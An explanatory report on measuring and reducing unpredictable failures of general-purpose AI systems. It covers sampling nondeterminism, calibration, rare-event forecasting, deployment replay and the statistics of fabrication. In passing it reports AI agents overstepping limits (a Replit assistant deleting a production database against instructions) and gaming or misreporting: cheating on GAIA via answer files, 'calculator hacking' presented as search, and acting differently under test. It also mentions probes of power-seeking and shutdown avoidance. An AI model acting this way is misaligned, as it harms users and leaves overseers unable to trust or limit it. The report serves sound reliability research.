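# Whether safeguards reduce unpredictable failures of general-purpose AI systems

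## What counts as a failure, a safeguard and a lower failure rate

A general-purpose AI system is an AI model, with the software around it, that can do many kinds of task, such as drafting a letter, summarising a contract or writing a program. These systems sometimes invent facts, write flawed code or take wrong actions, and it is hard to predict when. Developers and users try to make such failures rarer with safeguards, which range from extra training to a person who reads the output before anyone acts on it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), an assessment that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, concludes that current techniques lower failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

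The *International AI Safety Report* defines reliability as how far a system functions as its developer or user intends. A failure is then an output or action that departs from what they intended. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts, for a stated set of tasks and conditions.

Calculating a failure rate requires a count of uses as well as failures. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a public database of more than 2,000 court decisions since 2023 that involve AI-fabricated material. That total doesn't give a failure rate without a count of all the filings people prepared with AI over the same period. The total could rise even as the systems improved, because more people used them. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) therefore uses incident reports to sort causes and doesn't compute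 rates from them.

Researchers also disagree about whether a system fails when it declines to answer. Pan and colleagues count it as a success if the system stops or calls in a person because its reasoning is incomplete or lacks support. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) count every refusal as a failure in *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google test of questions that people find easy, because harmless basic questions give a system no reason to refuse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of attempts, and treating those refusals as correct would raise its score on the test's strictest measure from 63.0% to 67.4%. It is cleaner to report the failure rate separately from coverage, the share of requests that still get an answer once a safeguard is in place, because a system can reach a failure rate of zero by refusing every request.

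### Why the same request can succeed once and fail the next time

Most of these systems are built around a language model, which produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In a process called sampling, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. If at some point in an answer the right word has a probability of 90% and a wrong one 10%, the software will pick the wrong word in about one run in ten. Because every later token depends on the text so far, the rest of the answer may then follow from the mistake.

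A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At zero the software always takes the most probable token, but identical requests can still produce different answers. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025), Horace He asked the same model to tell him about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with identical wording and at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

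This happens because computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the service is. When He substituted routines that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the fastest version of these routines took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

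Both birthplaces were correct, since Queens is part of New York City, but the same mechanism can change a right answer to a wrong one. A fully repeatable system can still give the same wrong answer every time.

### Five kinds of failure

The *International AI Safety Report* sorts documented reliability problems into five groups. The best known is fabrication (often called hallucination), which means stating something false or invented as fact. A recent example comes from the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales. In April 2026 a senior prosecutor decided to continue prosecuting a boy over something he had allegedly done at age 11, and her written record of the decision referred three times to a court case that does not exist. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), the Guardian understands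 that the case came from an AI-generated answer to an internet search. The High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but found that the error did not affect the outcome. The CPS had cited a fictitious authority to the same court before, according to Rose's *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (2026).

Basic reasoning errors are slips in arithmetic, logic or cause and effect. Kelly and colleagues looked at wrong answers and found 132 cases in which a model slipped while carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step but then gave a different final answer. The smallest models made most of these slips.

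Systems also fail on inputs that differ from their training data. The standard example is an image classifier that makes mistakes when the lighting changes. Similarly, if someone alters a famous riddle in a detail that changes the answer, a language model may still give the textbook answer to the original. About 8% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* were of this sort or accepted a false premise in the question.

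The other two groups in the table concern agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take a series of actions with little or no human input between them. An agent's mistake with a tool can do damage directly. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) mention in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database, the live data a business runs on, despite instructions not to.

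Several agents working together can fail in ways that none of them would alone. The table's example is a group of agents that mismanages a shared resource because what benefits each agent conflicts with what benefits the group. Agents built on the same model may also fail on the same cases, which is called making correlated errors. Two agents that each fail on 4% of tasks would both fail on 0.16% of tasks if their errors were independent, but on 4% if their errors coincided completely. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that shared a model tended to fail together, though the *International AI Safety Report* notes that evidence from systems in real use is still limited.

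### Three senses of "unpredictable"

People who call these failures unpredictable may mean that nobody knows which request will fail, which run of the same request will fail, or what form the failure will take and how much harm it will do. A safeguard that helps with one of these problems may not help with another.

*Humanity's First Exam* distinguishes failures tied to a particular question from failures that vary between runs of the same question. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants, and put each question to 18 models six times. Their strictest measure is how often a model answers all four variants in a group correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers out of 16. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall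 came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong on others.

That average hides a large difference between models:

| | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | Right four times in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% |

Extra tries barely change the result for Astra, OpenAI's strongest model on the test, because its failures are concentrated on particular questions. If failures were random, a model that is right 97.8% of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time, but Astra scored 92.4% on the strict measure. Results for Luna, a much weaker model, vary a great deal from one try to the next. Repeating a question and taking the most common answer could plausibly correct some of Luna's failures but almost none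 of Astra's.

Rabanser and colleagues draw a similar distinction for agents. They ran each task five times and scored the consistency of the outcomes as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, then averaged over tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if all five runs succeed or all five fail, and 0.04 if three succeed. Constant failure gets full marks because the score is meant to capture only whether the next run will resemble the last. All 15 models they tested, released between early 2024 and mid 2026, had low or modest scores. Inconsistency matters most where nobody checks the work. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable as an autonomous system.

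Severity should be measured separately. In a simulated customer-service test, Rabanser and colleagues graded the severity of each rule breach as low, medium or high. The most common breach was a wrong charge or refund, and high-severity breaches were rare. They left this measure out of their overall reliability score because averaging could make an agent look good even if it did catastrophic harm 1% of the time.

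### Where safeguards act

A safeguard is any measure meant to lower the failure rate or the harm per failure, whether in training, in the surrounding software or in the way people use the system. It helps to sort safeguards by where they act.

Some safeguards change the model itself. Developers can train it further to be more factual, or include difficult inputs in training so that it handles them better later. Others leave the model unchanged and change the information it works from, mainly through retrieval, in which software fetches documents and gives them to the model to use in its answer. Others act on the output. A program can run the code that the model wrote, or a second model can check whether a cited source exists.

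Developers can also restrict what an agent is allowed to do. Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior employee's, while giving it no more access than untrusted software. A companion report to the *Singapore Consensus 2026*, an international document on AI safety research, lists ten principles for managing agents, including least privilege (an agent gets only the access its task needs) and interruptibility (people can stop it). Such limits don't necessarily make an agent less prone to error. If Replit's assistant had only been able to read the database, it might have made the same mistake without deleting anything.

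The last category is human review, in which a person approves an action in advance or checks the work afterwards. The categories don't fit every safeguard neatly. For example, many current models can spend more or less computation on reasoning before they answer, and increasing that computation is a safeguard that acts while the model is still producing its output.

### A worked example

A hypothetical system fails on 40 of 1,000 requests, a failure rate of 4%. Its developer adds a filter that withholds doubtful answers. The filter catches 30 of the 40 failures but also withholds 100 good answers.

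| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that reach the user | 40 | 10 |
| Good answers that reach the user | 960 | 860 |
| Requests with no answer | 0 | 130 |
| Coverage | 100% | 87% |
| Failures at a million requests a day | 40,000 | 10,000 |

The developer can truthfully announce a 75% reduction in failures. The remaining failure rate is 1% of requests, or 1.15% of the answers users receive (10 out of 870). Coverage has fallen by 13 percentage points, and good answers account for 10 of those points. At a million requests a day, 10,000 failures still reach users and 100,000 users don't receive an answer that would have been fine.

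The filter caught 30 failures by withholding 130 answers, whereas withholding 130 at random would have caught about five. Using it is worthwhile only if a failure is more than about 4.3 times as bad as a missing answer. Wrong drug doses easily meet that condition, but bad film recommendations may not. This calculation also treats all failures as equally harmful. If the ten that the filter missed are the most harmful of the 40, harm may have fallen by much less than 75%.

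### Crediting the safeguard

We assumed in the example that the filter caused the drop from 40 to 10. To show that it did, researchers need a controlled comparison, which tests the same system on the same tasks with and without one safeguard. Comparing this year's failure rate with last year's is not enough, because the model, the users and the test may all have changed.

Fixing a flawed test can make AI agents look safer even when the agents haven't changed. Earlier research had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer-service benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used. When they kept only the 26 sound tasks, the same agents' accuracy rose markedly, and nearly all of them looked safer and better at judging their own chances of success. A company that fixed its test in the same month as it introduced a safeguard might well have credited the safeguard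 with the improvement.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues made a controlled comparison by running the same models on the same questions at low and high reasoning effort. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the share of question groups with at least one error in 16 answers fell from 36.9% at low effort to 19.5% at high effort, a relative reduction of 47%. The effect depended heavily on the kind of task. The rate fell from 44.9% to 2.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 33.2% to 30.1% on questions about images. Someone who uses the model mainly to read charts should expect very little of the overall improvement.

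The measured failure rate also depends on chance, because runs differ. Ten failures in 1,000 requests would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.5% to 1.8%, or 5,000 to 18,000 failures a day in a system that handles a million daily requests. The result holds only for the configuration tested, and Pan and colleagues advise developers to retest the affected parts whenever they change the model, the prompt, a tool or the workflow.

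## Whether failures can be predicted before a system is used

A failure rate is an average, so it may lead a user to expect 40 failures in 1,000 requests, but the user would rather know which requests will fail. Researchers have tried to predict failures from the system's confidence in its work, the demands of the task, and patterns in smaller tests.

### The system's own confidence

The simplest method is for the software to ask the system, after it finishes a task, to rate from 0 to 100 how likely its answer is to be correct. This rating can help users decide whether to act on the result, but it comes too late to help them decide whether to give the system the task. Rabanser and colleagues chose this method because people who use commercial models through the standard interfaces usually can't see the internal probabilities that more complex methods need.

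Three measures show how good such ratings are. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. To calculate it, researchers sort the tasks into bins by stated confidence and compare each bin's average confidence (*c̄*) with its success rate (*ȳ*):

calibration = 1 − Σ (*n*/*N*) × |*ȳ* − *c̄*|

Here *n* is the number of tasks in a bin, *N* is the total number of tasks, and the sum runs over all bins.

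Discrimination is how well a confidence score ranks successes above failures. It is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence, with a tie usually counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. For each task, it squares the gap between the confidence *c*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the average from 1 so that higher is better:

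Brier score = 1 − (1/*N*) Σ (*c* − *y*)²

Suppose two systems each succeed on 80 of 100 tasks. System A gives 80% confidence on every task. System B gives 95% on the tasks it gets right and 20% on those it gets wrong.

| | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| System B | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

System A is perfectly calibrated but useless for spotting failures. Someone with time to check 20 answers would find about four of the 20 failures with system A, no better than picking answers at random, and all 20 with system B.

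### How well agents rate their own work

Rabanser and colleagues ran their 15 models as agents on two benchmarks. From GAIA, they used 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. From τ-bench, the simulated customer-service desk, they used the 26 sound tasks. They calculated twelve metrics: four of consistency, three of robustness, two of safety, and the three measures of confidence. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score.

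Reliability rose more slowly than accuracy over two years of model releases. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. Those ranges aren't directly comparable, because an agent that fails nearly every task in the same way still scores well on consistency. The confidence measures are more revealing:

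| Agents on the tracker | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Six with accuracy above 65% | 0.80 to 0.93 | 0.54 to 0.75 |
| Six with accuracy below 50% | 0.36 to 0.77 | 0.54 to 0.68 |

The more accurate agents are much better calibrated, but their confidence scores are hardly better at distinguishing successes from failures. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that newer training methods reduce overconfidence. Some of the improvement in calibration may come from higher accuracy alone. An agent that reports 85% confidence on every task is badly calibrated if it succeeds on 20% of them and well calibrated if it succeeds on 80%. Higher accuracy can't be the whole explanation, since Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

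Discrimination hasn't noticeably improved on GAIA, and some of the most recent models did worse than earlier ones. It has generally improved on τ-bench, but it started very low. Discarding the lowest-confidence answers on τ-bench would not have made most models' remaining answers more accurate on average than the full set. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had modestly useful confidence scores.

The most accurate agent on the tracker scored 0.54 on discrimination, barely better than chance. On the tracker's figures, 12 of the 15 agents had a worse Brier score than if they had given their own average success rate for every task. An operator who knows an agent's track record would therefore usually predict its success better from that record than from the confidence it reports.

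Accuracy also depends on how a request is worded, which limits how far test results apply to real use. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model rewrite each task in five ways, keeping the meaning but adding the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments that real users write. On the tracker, agents kept between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy. Simulated technical faults such as timeouts had a smaller effect, with 12 of the 15 agents keeping at least 95%. Rewording greatly reduced several models' accuracy on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to run a different web search.

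These results were corrected after four people independently pointed out a statistical error in the original formula for consistency of outcomes. That formula gave a task a score of zero unless every run had the same outcome. An agent that succeeded in four runs out of five therefore scored 0 on that task, whereas the corrected formula gives 0.36.

The team also found that agents could cheat on GAIA. The correct answers were in a file that the agents could open, and some agents went to websites that host them. Other bugs made the agents look worse than they were. For example, every task with an Excel spreadsheet failed because a software component was missing.

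The main conclusion held after the corrections and for newer models. Princeton University reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were clearly more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. The newest model on the tracker dates from May 2026, so the results may not hold for current models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, an essay on the first version of the study, concede that the trend could prove them wrong, since agents would be fully reliable within three years if reliability kept rising in a straight line. But they expect that going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They think an autonomous system in a high-stakes setting needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the unpredictability of its failures stops mattering.

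### The demands of the task

Predicting failure from a task's demands doesn't require the system to attempt the task first. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes such a method. A language model rates each task using 18 rubrics, each of which describes levels of one demand, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning or knowledge of natural science. *Scales++* (2025), which reuses the method to choose smaller test sets, used GPT-4o to rate every task from 0 to 5 on each demand.

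The system's results on the rated tasks then give it an ability level on each scale. Researchers can use the same ratings, plus one for how hard the answer is to guess, to build a second model, called an assessor, that predicts whether the system will succeed on a new task. Suppose a system handles most tasks that rate 4 for quantitative reasoning but fails most that rate 3 for spatial reasoning. The assessor would predict failure on a question about assembling a wardrobe that rates 3 for spatial reasoning, even if nobody had tested the system on furniture.

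The paper reports high predictive power on unfamiliar tasks, including entire benchmarks that were not used to build the assessor. This improves on ordinary benchmark scores, which predict performance on individual tasks poorly, even within the same benchmark. But unfamiliar benchmarks still consist of well-defined questions with known answers, and a real user's half-explained request is harder to rate.

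Most people use a cruder version of this method, checking the answers to hard questions and trusting the answers to easy ones. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), a study in *Nature*, found that larger models' failures weren't limited to hard tasks, so this habit can miss errors.

### Easy questions that models get wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* shows that this is still true of models released in late 2026. Kelly and colleagues wrote questions that looked easy and kept those that at least one of five models from earlier in the year got wrong at least once in four tries. Four people then answered the lead question of each group without tools, and the researchers kept the group only if at least three people got it right. On the remaining lead questions, 90.8% of individual human answers were correct, and most questions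 took people about a minute.

The five best models did better than that on a single try, but their scores dropped on the strictest measure, which requires 16 correct answers out of 16. Small gaps between models also widened on that measure. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points when all 16 answers had to be correct.

Human difficulty was a misleading guide to where models fail. People did worst on mathematical and algorithmic questions (76% correct) and best on questions about images (84%), while models did best on mathematical and algorithmic questions (98%) and worst on images (83%). Across 19 finer categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Models almost always solved the logical deductions that people found hardest, but had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures. Agreement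 among people did not help predict failures either, since models scored 89% on the questions that all four people solved and 93% on those that only three solved.

This reversal can be used to predict failures. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. In 31% of wrong answers the model misjudged a position, direction or path in an image, and in 23% it miscounted objects. The 73% figure partly reflects the mix of questions, since 58% of them included images. The researchers used a language model to classify the errors, but a second model from a different company gave almost the same figure, 72%.

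Predicting which question a model will fail within a category is much harder. The four variants in a group test the same skill at the same difficulty, so the rubrics described above should give all four nearly the same ratings. Yet when one of the 12 best models failed any variant in a group, it usually failed just one and answered the other three correctly on every try. Failing one variant only weakly predicted failing another. An assessor could flag the whole group as risky, but would have little basis for predicting which variant the model would fail.

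The mistakes of other models may be a better guide. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. The models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts at that variant, and 11 wrong answers on the other three variants combined. A developer could plausibly use the failures of older models to decide where to check a new one, although Kelly and colleagues didn't test this.

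These scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that models had failed. But they finished collecting the questions before 16 of the 18 models came out, so the failures aren't just quirks of the models they used for screening.

### From small tests to rare failures

Some failures are so rare that they may never occur in testing. A company might test a model on 1,000 requests, see nothing wrong, and release it to handle billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to forecast such failures from near misses.

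The researchers estimated each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a 1 in 1,000 chance will probably look harmless if the tester tries it once. But small chances add up, so if each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a failure, at least one failure is about 63% likely.

Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries grows in a regular way with the size of the set. If *p* is the probability for the worst query to expect among *n*, then approximately

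−ln *p* = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

They estimated the constants *C* and *k* from the ten highest probabilities in the test, then applied the formula to a larger *n*. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 0.01% and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 0.1%. The left-hand side of the formula falls by a quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, so the formula gives a probability of about 0.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and about 2% for the worst in 100,000.

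Researchers tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by far more than a factor of ten. A more conventional statistical curve did worse, with an average error of about 250-fold. Forecasts that are too low give developers false reassurance, and the conventional curve's forecasts were too low in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method.

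The method worked better on multiple-choice questions in which a model could choose to seek power or avoid being shut down. The average gap between the forecast and actual probabilities was 0.05. These questions test something closer to unintended failure than requests for dangerous instructions do, although a model's choice between two options may not match what it would do in a real task.

Such a forecast has two limits. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, but real use can exceed a test by a factor of a million or more. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, so the formula does not account for changes in what users ask for after release.

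Later methods measure these probabilities with less computation. Plain repetition becomes impractical for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which draws from a distribution where failures are more common and then corrects for the difference. With 1,000 samples, it closely matched most estimates that had taken 10,000 by plain repetition. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead repeatedly shift computation towards partly written responses that look likely to end in failure. Both techniques still need test queries that resemble real ones.

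### Replaying real conversations

Developers can draw realistic test queries from their existing users' conversations. Before releasing a model, OpenAI takes recent conversations with the previous model and removes identifying details and the old model's response, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The new model writes its own response, and an automated grader checks it for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of responses with a given problem is the forecast of how often that problem will occur after release.

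Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared such forecasts with what happened after release. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing disallowed sexual content or deceiving the user about using a tool, and analysed about 1.3 million conversations. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. They finalised the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, but used software they had updated after the model's release. They made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

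Replay correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where its rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate on average than simply assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 that changed substantially. Those that change substantially are the ones a developer most needs to know about, but the developer can't tell in advance which they will be.

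The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live service, rather than to changes in what users asked. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They also found, in retrospect, that an audit of replayed conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. This finding is encouraging, but it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour.

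Models can often recognise traditional tests and may behave differently as a result. Replay also avoids this problem. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations were tests, it identified nearly all of the traditional tests but only 5.1% of the replayed conversations. It wrongly labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, so the replayed conversations were about as convincing as real ones.

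Replay can't measure a behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and it depends on users continuing to ask for similar things. It works less well for outsiders, who don't have the private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The tracked categories cover disallowed content and misaligned actions, so it is unclear how well replay would forecast the rate of ordinary mistakes such as fabricated facts or faulty code.

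### Which kind of unpredictability has yielded most

Researchers have made the most progress in predicting what form failures will take. A developer with access to real conversations can estimate how often each known kind of misbehaviour will occur, typically to within a factor of two. Users can also expect a current model to have more trouble counting objects in a photograph than making a logical deduction. None of these methods predicts how much harm the failures will do.

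Predicting which request will fail is much harder. Assessors that rate the demands of a task look promising on benchmarks, but agents' confidence in their own work is a weak predictor of failure, and a model can fail one version of a question while reliably answering three others like it. Because outputs are sampled randomly, forecasters can usually give only a probability that a particular run of the same request will fail. The strongest models vary less between runs, which reduces this problem, but their remaining variation is no easier to predict.

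These forecasts are therefore more useful to a company deciding whether to release a model than to a person deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

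## Why models fabricate, and training them to decline

Models often state something false when they lack a fact, even though they could decline to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining causes errors for statistical reasons, and that many errors survive post-training because the usual tests reward guessing. In pretraining, a developer fits a model to a very large collection of text to produce a base model. In post-training, the developer turns the base model into an assistant, for example by training it on good answers or by rewarding answers that people prefer.

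"Why Language Models Hallucinate" begins with a test of DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model. The researchers asked it for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

### From judging statements to producing them

The first part of the argument compares producing valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid, a task Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. In Is-It-Valid, half the statements are valid ones from the training text, and half are errors drawn at random from all plausible errors.

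Any language model can do the judging task without further training, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to accept a statement as valid if its probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible errors, and to reject it otherwise.

Suppose a model used in this way wrongly accepts 10% of the errors. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the model must produce one of them more than 10% of the time.

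Suppose it also wrongly rejects 10% of the valid statements. Pretraining pushes the model to give the accepted statements about as much total probability as they have in the training text, here 90%. The remaining 10% falls on statements it rejects. Valid statements can account for very little of that 10%, because each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|*E*| and there are far fewer valid statements than errors. The model therefore produces rejected errors nearly another 10% of the time.

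The model therefore misjudges 10% of statements but produces errors about 20% of the time. In general:

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, *δ*, is the gap between the total probability the model gives the accepted statements and their total probability in the training text. When both corrections are small, a model must be good at recognising valid statements to be good at producing them.

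The bound can be very high for facts such as birthdays. If the training text never mentions a person, "born on 4 March" is as likely to come from the valid half of the judging task as from the other half. No method can do better than a coin toss, so the misjudgement rate is 50% and the lower bound on errors is close to 100%. That is about right, since a randomly chosen date is wrong 364 times in 365. By contrast, base models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples.

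### Facts that appear once

Most collections of text repeat some facts many times and omit others. Einstein's birthday appears in many places, for example, while a private person's may appear only in an obituary. Birthdays are arbitrary facts, meaning they follow no pattern that would let a model infer one from the rest. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact occurs exactly once. If 20% of the birthday examples give a birthday that occurs only once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

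A model might well remember a fact it has seen once, but such facts matter because they indicate how many facts the model has never seen. Alan Turing devised the estimate behind this reasoning. Suppose 20% of the statements in a large collection of birthdays concern people who appear only once. Turing's estimate is that about 20% of further questions from the same source will be about people who don't appear in the collection at all. The model can only guess at those birthdays, so it gets about 20% of all questions wrong even if it remembers everything it has seen.

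The estimate needs a lot of data. With *N* training examples, the full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

For birthdays, |*E*| is 364. With 1,000 examples, the third term is larger than 1, so the bound gives no information about the error rate. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the error rate must be at least 18% minus *δ*. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some training method can keep the error rate close to the singleton rate, so the bound is nearly as strong as it could be.

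### What the argument assumes

The proof assumes that every statement in the training text is valid and that users' questions resemble that text. Neither assumption holds in practice. Kalai and colleagues expect this to make real error rates higher, because models also repeat errors from their training text and do worse on unfamiliar questions. The calculation for arbitrary facts also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way. The argument doesn't depend on how the model works internally or on whether it generates text one word at a time.

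The most important assumption is that *δ* is small. Standard pretraining tends to make it small, because a model that assigned too much or too little probability to the accepted statements would fit the training text better if those probabilities were rescaled. A small *δ* is a weak form of the calibration described in the previous section. Post-training can undo this calibration, so the bound doesn't carry over to the finished assistant.

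The theory also defines errors crudely. A biography with one wrong date counts the same as one invented from start to finish. If a user asks about phones but means landlines, an answer about mobile phones may count as valid because validity depends only on the question and the response.

Models can make false statements even when they have all the information they need. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten tries. The correct answer is 1. The model receives the word as four tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly, which was much more useful than declining to answer would have been.

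### Whether fabrication is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues argue that errors are inevitable only for base models, although some writers have concluded from results like these that language models will always fabricate. Their counterexample is a system that answers questions stored in a database, uses a calculator for well-formed arithmetic, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. This system is consistent with the bound because "I don't know" appears far more often in its output than in ordinary text, which makes *δ* large.

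OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article about the paper, argues that fabrication could fall to zero even though accuracy will never reach 100%. Some questions have no answer that anyone could find, but a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

The counterexample proves that a system can avoid fabrication, but this one would be of little use to most people because it can't write a letter or explain a contract. Kalai and colleagues cite other theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The open question is therefore how much coverage a developer must give up for each fabrication avoided. Retrieval, the subject of the next section, reduces what a model has to remember, but when a search finds nothing, the model still has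 to guess or decline.

### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to decline more often, and developers do use it to reduce false statements such as common misconceptions. The second part of the argument is that this doesn't go further because most tests reward guessing. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has a probability *p* of guessing correctly, a guess earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing never scores worse than declining, even when *p* is 1 in 365.

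Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests and found that nine graded answers strictly as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades each response from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fair response that contains fabrications. A developer who chooses between two versions of a model by their scores on these tests will tend to pick the one that guesses.

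Two of OpenAI's own models show how much accuracy can hide. The results come from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. The models differ in many ways besides their readiness to decline, so the table doesn't measure the effect of any one change in training.

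### A penalty that makes declining worthwhile

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. The test's instructions would state a confidence threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with a probability *p* of being right can then expect an answer to earn:

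*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying by 1 − *t* turns this into *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. Answering is therefore better than declining exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

| Threshold *t* | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
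| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

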